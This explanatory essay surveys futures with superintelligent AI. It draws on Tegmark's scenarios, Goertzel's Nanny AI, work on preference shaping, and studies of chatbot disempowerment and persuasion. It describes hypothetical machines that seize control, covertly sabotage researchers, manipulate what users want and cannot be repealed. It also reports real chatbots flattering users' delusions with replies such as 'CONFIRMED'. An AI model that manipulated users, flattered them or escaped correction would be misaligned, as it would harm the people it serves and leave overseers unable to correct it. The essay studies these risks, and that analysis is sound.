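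Earlier dictatorships could not watch everyone. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the East German secret police, recalled that he could listen to only 40 telephones at a time and had to drop one whenever he added another. Computers have removed that limit. In Tegmark's version of the future, a bureaucracy rules instead of a dictator, and its members all watch one another, so nobody can change the rules. It has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the records. Most people have never heard of it and don't miss it, and the occasional freethinker learns to keep quiet.

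This scenario has become harder to bring about since 2017, when Tegmark could assume that the monitoring software would be far less capable than a person. The AI models that can now sift through millions of conversations are general-purpose, and models of that kind also help to design their own successors. A state that used them to enforce a ban on AI research would have to keep much of the technology it was banning and, for thousands of years, stop its own officials from improving it.

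Reversion means destroying AI and everyone who understands it. In Tegmark's story, a small group that controls a superintelligence releases an engineered disease and blames terrorists. About 100 million people survive, none of whom know any science. Robots then flatten the cities, teach the survivors to farm as people did 1,500 years ago, and dismantle one another. A nuclear explosion destroys the last robots and the superintelligence. At today's population, the plan would kill about 99 people in every 100 and give humanity a little over a thousand years without AI. After that, somebody would probably reinvent it, or an asteroid would strike when people had no way to deflect it.

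This is perhaps the least plausible of the twelve scenarios. It breaks no law of physics, but it requires a very strange motive. People who own the most powerful machine in history, and could use it for almost anything, would have to choose to kill nearly everyone and then blow up the machine.

People would still be in danger if they avoided superintelligence. Tegmark thinks the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war is very likely higher than one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war within 10,000 years would be 99.995%. Most scientists guess that some people would survive such a war.

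### Newer classifications

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible futures by what experts expect. Some experts think the first country or company to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else (the dominance doctrine). Others expect its makers to lose control of it, so that humanity dies out or becomes permanently powerless (the extinction doctrine). A more varied group expects AI to replace people in much or nearly all of their work, without producing an unbeatable weapon or ending civilisation (the replacement doctrine). Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the three.

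The experts disagree mainly about whether AI will soon become overwhelmingly powerful and whether anyone could control it if it did. Believers in dominance answer yes to both. They argue that even a short lead could be decisive once AI does the research. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader on the same path. If AI's capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. The rival's chances then depend on whether it can steal or copy the work, and on whether a 64-fold lead by some measure is enough to disarm a country with nuclear weapons.

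The dominance doctrine corresponds to Tegmark's enslaved god, a confined superintelligence that serves whoever controls it. Tegmark adds that the winners would then have to pass the machine on to sensible successors, generation after generation, without a power grab or a slow change into something horrible. Most organisations fall apart within decades. He names the Catholic Church as the only one that has lasted two thousand years, and some of its critics think it has changed too much while others think it has changed too little.

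Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, in which humans lose control but live rather well, does not fit the doctrine of any of the three camps. Slower versions of the replacement doctrine have become harder to defend now that AI leads about a quarter of the research at a major AI developer. A supporter could fairly answer that automating a laboratory is easier than automating a hospital.

The extinction doctrine covers both death and permanent disempowerment, which are very different outcomes for people. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat them as separate endpoints, with an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation as a third. They define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, with no realistic way to regain it.

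Handing decisions to machines does not by itself meet this definition. A city that lets software run its traffic lights keeps its power as long as the council can choose different software. But the definition covers several of Tegmark's futures in which humans survive: the zookeeper, the permanent surveillance state, and, if nobody can end it, the rule of a benevolent dictator or a protector god. A well-stocked bunker might save the species from extinction, but it would not help people who are alive and comfortable but unable to change anything.

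In *On visions of a good future for humanity in a world with artificial superintelligence* (2026), the economist Jakub Growiec asks whether a future under machine control could still be good. He expects a superintelligence to seek control whatever its goals are, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats. It might take over violently, or so slowly that nobody notices. Or people might willingly hand over part of their control and then suddenly lose the rest.

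Whether the result was good would depend on what humanity wants, a question Growiec believes has an empirical answer. People try to control their surroundings by surviving and having children, gathering resources, using them efficiently, and looking for better ways to do all of this. Their separate efforts often add up to something none of them would have chosen. Nearly everyone is cautious, for example, but humanity as a whole has always tried out its dangerous inventions. Growiec expects one of a handful of unusual people, perhaps the head of a company or a politician, to switch on the first superintelligence because a rival might otherwise do so.

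He argues that if humanity knew enough and could coordinate perfectly, it would want to control as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible and to be subordinate to no one. A kind machine ruler could satisfy only the first half of that wish, because even if it gave people a galaxy each, they would still have a ruler.

Growiec may overestimate how much people want control. Many people willingly hand it to a surgeon, a ship's captain or a spouse who is better with money, though they can usually get a second opinion, leave the ship at the next port or ask to see the bank statements.

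## Could a protective machine stifle natural human impulses?

A machine that cared only about people's welfare could still stop them from doing things they badly wanted to do. Philosophers call it paternalism to interfere with people's choices for what one believes is their own good. A father who takes scissors away from a toddler is being paternalistic, and so is a state that fines motorcyclists for riding without helmets. Neither does much damage, because the toddler will be allowed to use scissors in a few years and the motorcyclists can still ride. But a superintelligent machine could treat adults this way in every part of life, for as long as they lived.

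A machine stifles an impulse if people still feel it but have no real way left to act on it. (A machine might also alter people until they stopped feeling the impulse, which is a separate worry.)

### Three ways to protect people too much

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is the classic account of this problem. In the story, a man named Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival shop opens, staffed entirely by small black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer free trials and tell Underhill that they have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. Their brochure shows a woman stooping over a stove, typing wearily and toiling at a huge industrial machine. In matching pictures, a humanoid does each job while she relaxes, lies on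 a beach and dances.

The humanoids do what they promise. They take over the police and the banks, put Underhill out of business, and stop people from doing anything that might hurt them. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of *The Humanoids*, a volume that reprints the story, they forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". They operate on the brains of people who resist, who come home content. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them to be proof against human misuse after a war over one of his earlier discoveries destroyed his planet. As a result, he cannot stop them either. In the last scene, Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

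Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the feeling behind the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother was terrified of the place and kept him in a crib for too long, and he felt overprotected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". The story isn't evidence of how real machines would behave, but it shows at least three ways protection can stifle people, which call for different remedies.

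The humanoids' main method is prohibition. People know what they may not do, and they can resent it.

A machine could also permit an activity but remove every hazard from it. Suppose teenagers may still jump off the harbour wall, but the machine has deepened the water, padded the stones and stationed a robot lifeguard below the surface. It is very good that nobody will break their neck there again. But the teenagers came partly to show that they were brave, and they may stop coming once jumping no longer takes courage. Most safety measures do not have this effect. Ropes have not spoiled climbing, and antibiotics took nothing of value from people who would otherwise have died of an infected scratch. The effect depends on whether the danger was part of the appeal. Removing every hazard would also reduce people's privacy, since the machine would have to keep watching to step in on time. It might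 well have reason to read an eleven-year-old's locked diary, in case she was planning to run away.

Finally, a machine could do things before people can try. Early in the story, Underhill repairs a sagging screen on the kitchen door with a hammer and nails. He once dreamed of building power stations and still enjoys working with his hands, and he is whistling by the time he finishes. A humanoid would have repaired the screen before he got home. The brochure is right that few people would miss the typing, but the same service would also have taken away his pleasure in mending the screen.

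Within one household this is easy to fix, because the machine can wait until someone asks for help. It is harder when many people are working on the same thing. A mathematician can ask the machine not to tell her the solution to a problem, but if her colleagues ask for it, she will probably soon hear it from them.

### Life under a benevolent dictator

The superintelligence in Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario is a far more considerate ruler than the humanoids. Its goal is to work out what utopia would be for creatures with humans' evolved preferences, and to create it. Its makers made sure it would not simply maximise the happiness people report, since it could do that by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It has ended poverty and disease, and its machines do all the necessary work. Everyone has a bracelet or an implant through which it can watch, sedate, punish or execute them at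 any moment, and most people think this is a good arrangement.

Because people want different things, the machine has divided the Earth into sectors. One is for learning, one for art, and one for food, sex and parties, with drugs that cause neither hangovers nor addiction. In the traditional sector, people live off the land without risk of famine. Each of the many religious sectors strictly enforces the rules of its own faith. Travel between sectors takes very little time, so someone can spend a week studying physics, party at the weekend and then recover on a beach. Wherever children are born, the machine teaches them that the other sectors exist and that they are free to move.

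Each sector has its own laws, except the libertarian sector, which has none. A few universal laws apply everywhere, including bans on harming other people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. The machine carries out every punishment itself, because a person who punished someone else would break the ban on harm. Anyone who breaks a local law outside the prison sector can either accept the punishment or leave that sector for ever. Tegmark gives the example of two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or they can leave and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too.

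This clever design would settle many of today's quarrels about how everyone should live, but Tegmark also describes inhabitants who are unhappy with it. Some want a say in how their society is run but do not dare to ask for it. Some want more children than the machine's population policy allows. Gun enthusiasts hate the weapons ban, and some scientists resent being unable to build a superintelligence of their own. Many people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors, fear that their children will move there, and wish they could impose their own morals on the whole planet. Others are bored. They can climb rocks or rediscover scientific laws, but they know that the machine has already done the science and would give them almost anything else they asked for.

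Some of these complaints deserve more sympathy than others. Wanting to impose one's morals on strangers is a natural impulse, but the machine is right to frustrate it. Many countries already restrict weapons, and the ban on rival machines might be the only thing keeping everyone alive.

The complaint about children is more serious, and better medicine would make it worse. A population stays the same size when births equal deaths, so a stable population of eight billion has room for 100 million births a year if people live for 80 years, but only 8 million if they live for 1,000. Couples could still have about two children each, but only two in a thousand years. Children under ten would make up one person in a hundred instead of one in eight. Settling other planets would make room for more, but until then a couple who wanted five children would have to persuade other people to have fewer.

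The complaint about having no say also casts doubt on the dictator's popularity. Tegmark's dissidents keep quiet because they think challenging the machine would be suicidal, so they would have good reason to tell a pollster they liked the government even if they didn't.

### What is a season of climbing worth?

Tegmark's examples of universal laws protect people from one another, and he does not mention a ban on risking one's own life. A machine with a slightly different idea of human flourishing could easily add such a ban.

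Consider a climber who can expect to live another 40 years, and who wants to spend a season in mountains where her risk of dying is 1 in 1,000. On average, the season will cost her

1/1,000 × 40 years = 0.04 years, or about 15 days of life.

A machine that counts only years lived will forbid the trip, no matter how much she loves climbing. It will also forbid many things that nobody thinks of as dangerous. If driving to see an old friend carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, the drive shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by about 21 minutes on average. The machine will allow it only if seeing friends makes people live longer. The exercise might add more than 15 days to the climber's life, but then the machine would tell her to train without making the climb.

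A machine that also counts what climbing is worth to her may reach a different answer. Let p be the risk of death, L the number of years she has left, and v the extra value of the season to her, compared with whatever else she would have done, measured in years of ordinary life. The machine allows the trip if

v > pL.

Here v has to be more than 15 days. If she would gladly give up a month of ordinary life for a season in the mountains, she should go. If she is only going to please her boyfriend and would swap the whole trip for a long weekend by the sea, she should stay home.

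Longer lives would make the machine stricter. Someone with 1,000 years ahead of her would lose a year on average by taking the same 1-in-1,000 risk, so a machine that had cured ageing would have a much better case for keeping people off mountains. The machine could also make climbing safer. If rescue drones cut the risk to 1 in 25,000, her average loss would again be about 15 days, though she might not enjoy climbing with a drone hovering below her.

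The formula leaves out the climber's children, who could lose their mother, and the people who would have to search for her body. It also leaves out who should decide. Even a machine that knew exactly how much she valued climbing would be making the choice for her. Someone who believes that adults may take risks with their own lives would want the machine to tell her about the 15 days and then let her go, even if the risk outweighed what she would gain from the trip. People are not very good at judging risks of 1 in 1,000, so the information could help her.

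### Machines that would interfere less

A machine with a narrower job might leave more room for human impulses. Tegmark's gatekeeper has the single goal of preventing anyone from building another superintelligence, with as little interference as possible. It might begin by promoting the idea of human self-rule. If researchers still tried to build a rival, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of their progress. It would not interfere with climbing, gun ownership or large families, but it would also do nothing to prevent terrible suffering or even human extinction.

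A gatekeeper would stifle curiosity more than any other impulse. A scientist could spend 30 years on research that the machine was secretly sabotaging, then retire believing she had never been good enough. A published ban would at least have let her work on something else. The gatekeeper might also have to interfere more than one would expect from its modest goal. Since AI now does much of the work of building better AI, the machine might have to restrict ordinary programming tools too. In Conn's summary of the scenario, people have helper robots of slightly less than human intelligence, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

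Tegmark's protector god is a superintelligent machine that wants people to be happy. It hides because it thinks they will be happier if they feel in control of their own lives. Tegmark imagines that such a machine could have secretly given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, and that it could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone attributed to luck. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares this to Britain's wartime codebreakers, who knew about German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only some of them so that the Germans would not realise their code had been broken. The machine must also withhold inventions that people could not plausibly have made themselves.

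A climber under the protector god would feel the same fear and pride that climbers have always felt. She might not know that the machine had stopped a falling rock above her head. If she found out, she might feel cheated, like a chess player who learns that an opponent has been losing on purpose. The machine also could not save every climber, because people would start to wonder why nobody ever died in the mountains.

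### Goertzel's Nanny AI

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a guardian that would be temporary. Tegmark thinks it resembles the protector god without the hiding, but its main purpose is closer to the gatekeeper's. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted a machine that would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to build a much more intelligent machine safely. He would give it these powers and tasks:

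- It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes.
- It would have access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical places.
- It would control a huge force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes.
- It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
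- It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

Goertzel would also build in these limits:

- It would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it had misunderstood its goals.
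- It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel says he hates bosses and finds the idea of a Nanny odious, but he defends it much as people defend government. He thinks nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that human agencies are too slow to monitor it. He doesn't want to ban new technology forever. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly more intelligent machine that was sure to stay friendly. If he is right about all this, it makes sense to build the Nanny first.

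The limit based on majority opinion is weaker than it looks. If fifty risky pastimes, such as climbing and free diving, were each the favourite of a different 2% of humanity, the Nanny could ban them one at a time, and each ban would take away nothing the other 98% cared about. A strong majority need not oppose any single ban, yet after all fifty everyone would have lost their favourite pastime. People might see what was coming and oppose all the bans together, in which case the limit would protect them. But the Nanny would decide whether the bans counted as one action or fifty, and it would rely on its own forecast of public opinion instead of holding a vote.

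The Nanny's task of abolishing involuntary death is just as open to interpretation. A climber who falls has chosen the risk but not the death. Depending on whether such a death counts as involuntary, the Nanny should either let her climb or close the mountains to climbers.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But his machine would hand over to a more intelligent AI, so people would not necessarily be in charge afterwards. He admits that the figure of 200 years is arbitrary, and it could be too long or too short. If people learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, he suggests they might restart the Nanny. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers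 a version that would hold back vastly superhuman AI for ever.

### Would a Nanny be easier to make safe?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of advanced AI, objected in 2012 that building a safe Nanny might require solving most of the alignment problem first. A machine that powerful would have to interpret "involuntary" as people do, predict what they would oppose, and stay bound by both constraints for two centuries without exploiting a loophole. Engineers who could build it would already know most of what they needed to build a friendly superintelligence. If they tried without that knowledge, they might give control of the world's robot factories to a machine they did not understand.

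Goertzel had partly answered this objection in 2011. He thought the really difficult problem was keeping a machine's goals the same while it redesigns itself to become vastly more intelligent, and the Nanny would never redesign itself in this way. That does make the job easier, but a machine that never changes its goals will also keep any mistakes its makers put into them. Goertzel hoped the Nanny would listen when people pointed these out, though he conceded that it could misunderstand the instruction to listen too.

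He also assumed that programmers would write the machine's goals into it explicitly. He accepted that the task might be harder if the designers had only a weak understanding of how their machine worked, and today's leading AI models are much closer to that case. Their developers shape them through training instead, and nobody can read a list of goals from a finished model. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is therefore stronger now than when they made it.

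### What separates a law from stifling

A machine that prevented every murder would frustrate a natural human impulse, as laws against duelling do, and nearly everyone would be glad of it. It would also leave people freer to act on other impulses. For example, parents who did not have to worry about violent strangers could let their children wander further from home.

Some people also want help restraining themselves. A smoker trying to quit may ask her husband to hide the cigarettes, and she may thank him for refusing to hand them over at midnight. A machine could do this very well. But the husband is acting on her instructions, and she can change her mind and walk to the shop.

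Goertzel's best argument is that delay would give people time to think. A mistake with a superintelligent machine might be permanent, and 200 years is short compared with the future that people could lose. But people would have to use the time well, and a population with no disease or poverty might feel little urgency about solving a difficult technical problem. The Nanny would also have to let researchers experiment enough to learn how to build a safe superintelligence without letting them build a dangerous one by accident, which may be very hard.

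People could also try to delay superintelligence themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes one such proposal, whose supporters still want controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education. Goertzel doubted that rival countries would go along with this, and he may be right. A human ban would also be easier to evade than one enforced by a machine that could watch everybody, but people could lift it if it turned out to be a mistake.

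That possibility is part of what separates an ordinary law from stifling. A restraint is easier to accept if people agreed to it, can appeal when it is applied unfairly, can go somewhere else to escape it, and can repeal it. Actual laws often fall short. Nobody asks newborn babies whether they consent to the tax code, for instance, and emigrating is expensive. But the machines do worse on nearly every count:

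| Restraint | Did people agree to it? | Can they appeal? | Can they leave? | Can they repeal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in a working democracy | Indirectly, through elections | Yes, in court | Usually, at a cost | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | Its makers did, and most people now approve | Tegmark mentions no way to | They can change sectors but cannot escape the universal laws | No |
| Gatekeeper | Perhaps, before anyone switched it on | No, and they may not notice its interference | No | No |
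| Protector god | No, many doubt that it exists | No | No | No |
| Nanny AI | Perhaps, if governments built it together | They can suggest that it has misread its goals | No | No, but it must hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |

Repeal is the most important of these protections because it lets people correct mistakes that everyone made at the start. In 1920 the United States banned the sale of alcohol, largely for the good of the people who drank it. The ban had plenty of public support at first, but by 1933 enough Americans had changed their minds to end it. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after it took control and nobody could undo the mistake.

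Giving people a way to repeal the machine's rules would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the off switch or the list of rules would have enormous power. Sledge made the humanoids impossible to command for this reason, after seeing what people did with his last invention.

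## Could machines change what people want, and do today's systems do so?

Preference shaping means changing what people want instead of giving them what they wanted. If a machine closed the mountains, a climber would still want to climb and might spend years campaigning to reopen them, but she would not campaign if the machine had talked her into gardening instead.

People shape one another's preferences all the time. A grandmother who gets a boy to like olives has changed what he wants, and he will probably always be glad of it. Advertisers change people's preferences for money. Teachers do it too, and most parents expect them to.

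### Why changing the person can be cheaper

Suppose a man lives on a noisy street, and his home is 10 units louder than he wants on some scale of noise. A machine could make his home quieter by fitting thicker windows and rerouting lorries, at a cost of 1 per unit. It could also change what he wants by talking to him every evening until traffic no longer bothers him, at a cost of 0.2 per unit. Its makers want him to end up satisfied, with the machine spending as little as possible.

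If the machine closes x units of the gap by changing the street and the other 10 − x by changing the man, it spends

1 × x + 0.2 × (10 − x) = 2 + 0.8x.

This is lowest when x is zero. The machine spends 2 instead of 10, the street stays just as loud, and the man is fully satisfied. The machine will not quieten the street even a little, since each unit of real quiet costs an extra 0.8. It needs no ill will to do this, because changing the man is the cheapest way to do its job.

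The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If changing the man's mind cost 1.5 per unit, the machine would fit the windows instead. But for a machine that is much better at talking than at building, changing someone's mind will tend to be easier, and today's chatbots do little besides talk.

The makers could add a penalty for changing him, and any penalty above 0.8 per unit would send the machine back to the windows. But they would have to measure how much the machine had changed him, leaving out changes that would have happened anyway. They would also need to allow for wishes that no machine can grant. If the man wanted his late wife back, helping him live with her death might be the kindest thing anyone could do.

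### Which version of a person should a machine serve?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a machine built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the mathematics in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Engineers usually train a machine with a reward function, a rule that scores whatever happens, and assume the rule stays fixed. In their model, the score depends on the person's state of mind, which the machine's own actions can change.

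In one example, a machine can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea, so he rates the first round −100. But that round turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later round +100. His ratings total −100 after one round, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. A machine that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three rounds ahead, will therefore convert him.

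Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period roughly follow this rule. Such training can reward a system for changing what its users want, but that doesn't show that any particular system has learned how to do so. A system may get many more clicks by showing people what they already like.

Serving the wants that Bob had at the start also carries risks. If he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the machine would keep him one and push him back whenever he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to write even after he comes to hate it.

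They compared eight rules for deciding which wants should count, and found a serious fault in each. Six of them are:

| Whose wants the machine serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh his first one |
| The person at the end | It may do anything to him, as long as he approves afterwards |
| The person at the start | It stops him changing his mind, or holds him to an ambition he now hates |
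| The person he would have become without the machine | It gives up on helping him to become any wiser than that |
| One version that the designers think is right | The designers have to know which version that is |
| Every version he could become | It may hardly ever be allowed to act |

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, lets the machine act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no machine. This is an attractive test for influence on people, but in Bob's case the machine can pass it only by leaving him alone. A tutor or a therapist might fail it too, since some version of the pupil or patient would rather have gone without the help.

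Making the machine short-sighted does not solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from spending weeks converting Bob, but it will still show him a misleading headline, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

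### Could someone live a good life on a machine's instructions?

Amodei worries about the effects of ordinary business. He asks whether powerful AIs could invent a new religion and convert millions of people to it, whether most people could end up "addicted" in some way to talking with AI, and whether people could end up "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them exactly what to do and say. People puppeted this way might have good lives, but he thinks they would lack freedom or any pride of accomplishment. He imagines this happening without force, as companies follow their usual incentives and customers agree to each step.

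Suppose a shy man wears an earpiece that suggests a joke for his job interview, and he gets the job. It also tells him when to apologise to his sister, what to say on a first date and, two years later, when to propose. Every suggestion is good, and he can take the earpiece out whenever he likes. But after ten years of marriage, he doesn't know whether his wife would have liked him without its advice.

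The man with the earpiece may still want what he wanted before. He wanted a job and a wife, and he has both, but he has lost most of his own part in getting them. That differs from what the man on the noisy street lost, though it could lead to the same loss. People often find out what they want by making choices and regretting some of them, and the man with the earpiece gets very little practice at choosing.

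Human founders have converted millions of people with much less help than an AI could give, so the religion may be less far-fetched than it sounds. An AI could hold a separate conversation with every potential convert and keep answering their doubts. But most new religions have stayed small, and a rival AI could argue against this one.

Amodei's remedy is to ensure that AI models serve their users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. Carroll and colleagues describe a case that would test this. A woman called Alice tells her AI assistant, for the sake of her health, to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Thoughtful people could disagree about whether the assistant should place the order.

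### What researchers found in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's maker. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations, and worked from summaries.

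They were looking for situational disempowerment, which means that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or that their judgments and actions cease to reflect their own values, in a given situation. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower her in three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** It convinces her that the forest is only scrubland, when it is home to endangered species.
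- **Value judgment distortion:** She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the AI pressures her into the view that people's economic needs should come first.
- **Action distortion:** She is short of time and asks the AI to write her comment to the planners, and the comment does not express what she thinks.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, or what she does after the conversation. So Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could easily mislead the patient, but most doctors don't. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or actions the user took because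 of a false belief.

Severe potential reality distortion, such as an AI confirming a user's belief in a government plot against him, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of abuse or thoughts of suicide. Distortions were more common when users were vulnerable.

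These are small percentages of a very large number. If people had 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day, the same rates would give:

| What the raters looked for | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | Over 300,000 |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe potential for value judgment distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 10,000 to 76,000 |
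| Severe potential for action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 10,000 to 76,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs of actual value judgment distortion | None found | Unknown |

The raters also looked for actual harm in moderate cases, so the 48,000 are not a subset of the 76,000. The table counts conversations, so one person could account for dozens of them in a bad month. Because these cases are so rare, even a low rate of rating errors matters a great deal. If the raters wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, they would add about 50,000 false cases a day. But they must also have missed many real cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice do not usually go back and tell it. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

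The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

### Why people liked the riskier conversations

In most of the worrying conversations, the AI gave users what they asked for. It distorted reality mainly by agreeing too warmly with what people already believed, and it rarely made things up. Some users told it that they were prophets or that spies were following them, and it answered "CONFIRMED". Others asked it to judge a boyfriend. Some asked it to write their romantic messages in full, and it supplied the text, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. This is Amodei's puppeting on a small scale. A few of these users came back upset and wrote things like "it wasn't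 me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had actually come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, probably because they often knew they had made a mistake. Such ratings can help identify harm when users notice it, but they also reward harmful conversations that users enjoy.

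AI companies partly train their models on what people prefer, which could push a model in the same direction as the machine on the noisy street. Sharma and colleagues tested one step of this process. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgment, and collected up to 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would like best, to select from the replies. The selected replies took over the user's judgment about as often as replies picked at random, so the program pushed models neither towards the problem nor away from it.

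Another, more innocent explanation for the high ratings is that some people may want to hand over certain decisions, and may be right to. For example, someone who can't write a condolence letter and sends one that an AI wrote may have said exactly what he meant.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. People were talking to Claude more about personal matters, but the share also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase continued gradually for months afterwards. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have been leaving ratings. If a model makes fewer plain mistakes, fewer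 people will give a thumbs down for problems like a broken spreadsheet formula, and emotional conversations will make up more of the rated sample.

All this evidence is a year old, comes from one company's chatbot, and lacks a comparison group. People believed in conspiracies and sent messages they regretted long before chatbots existed, and some of these users might have done worse if they had talked to a bad-tempered friend instead.

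### Can AI talk people round?

Experiments can provide the missing comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a proposal about British policy, from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to raise their rating. They then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

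The researchers gave the human side every advantage they could think of. It included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them tried again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points out of 100) |
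|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was only as persuasive as the coached ones. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. False claims persuaded people roughly as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

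In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers gave people a new chance to donate.

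The people in these experiments had agreed to listen to an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people who are using it for other things. They built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for four weeks, so that the voters would get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

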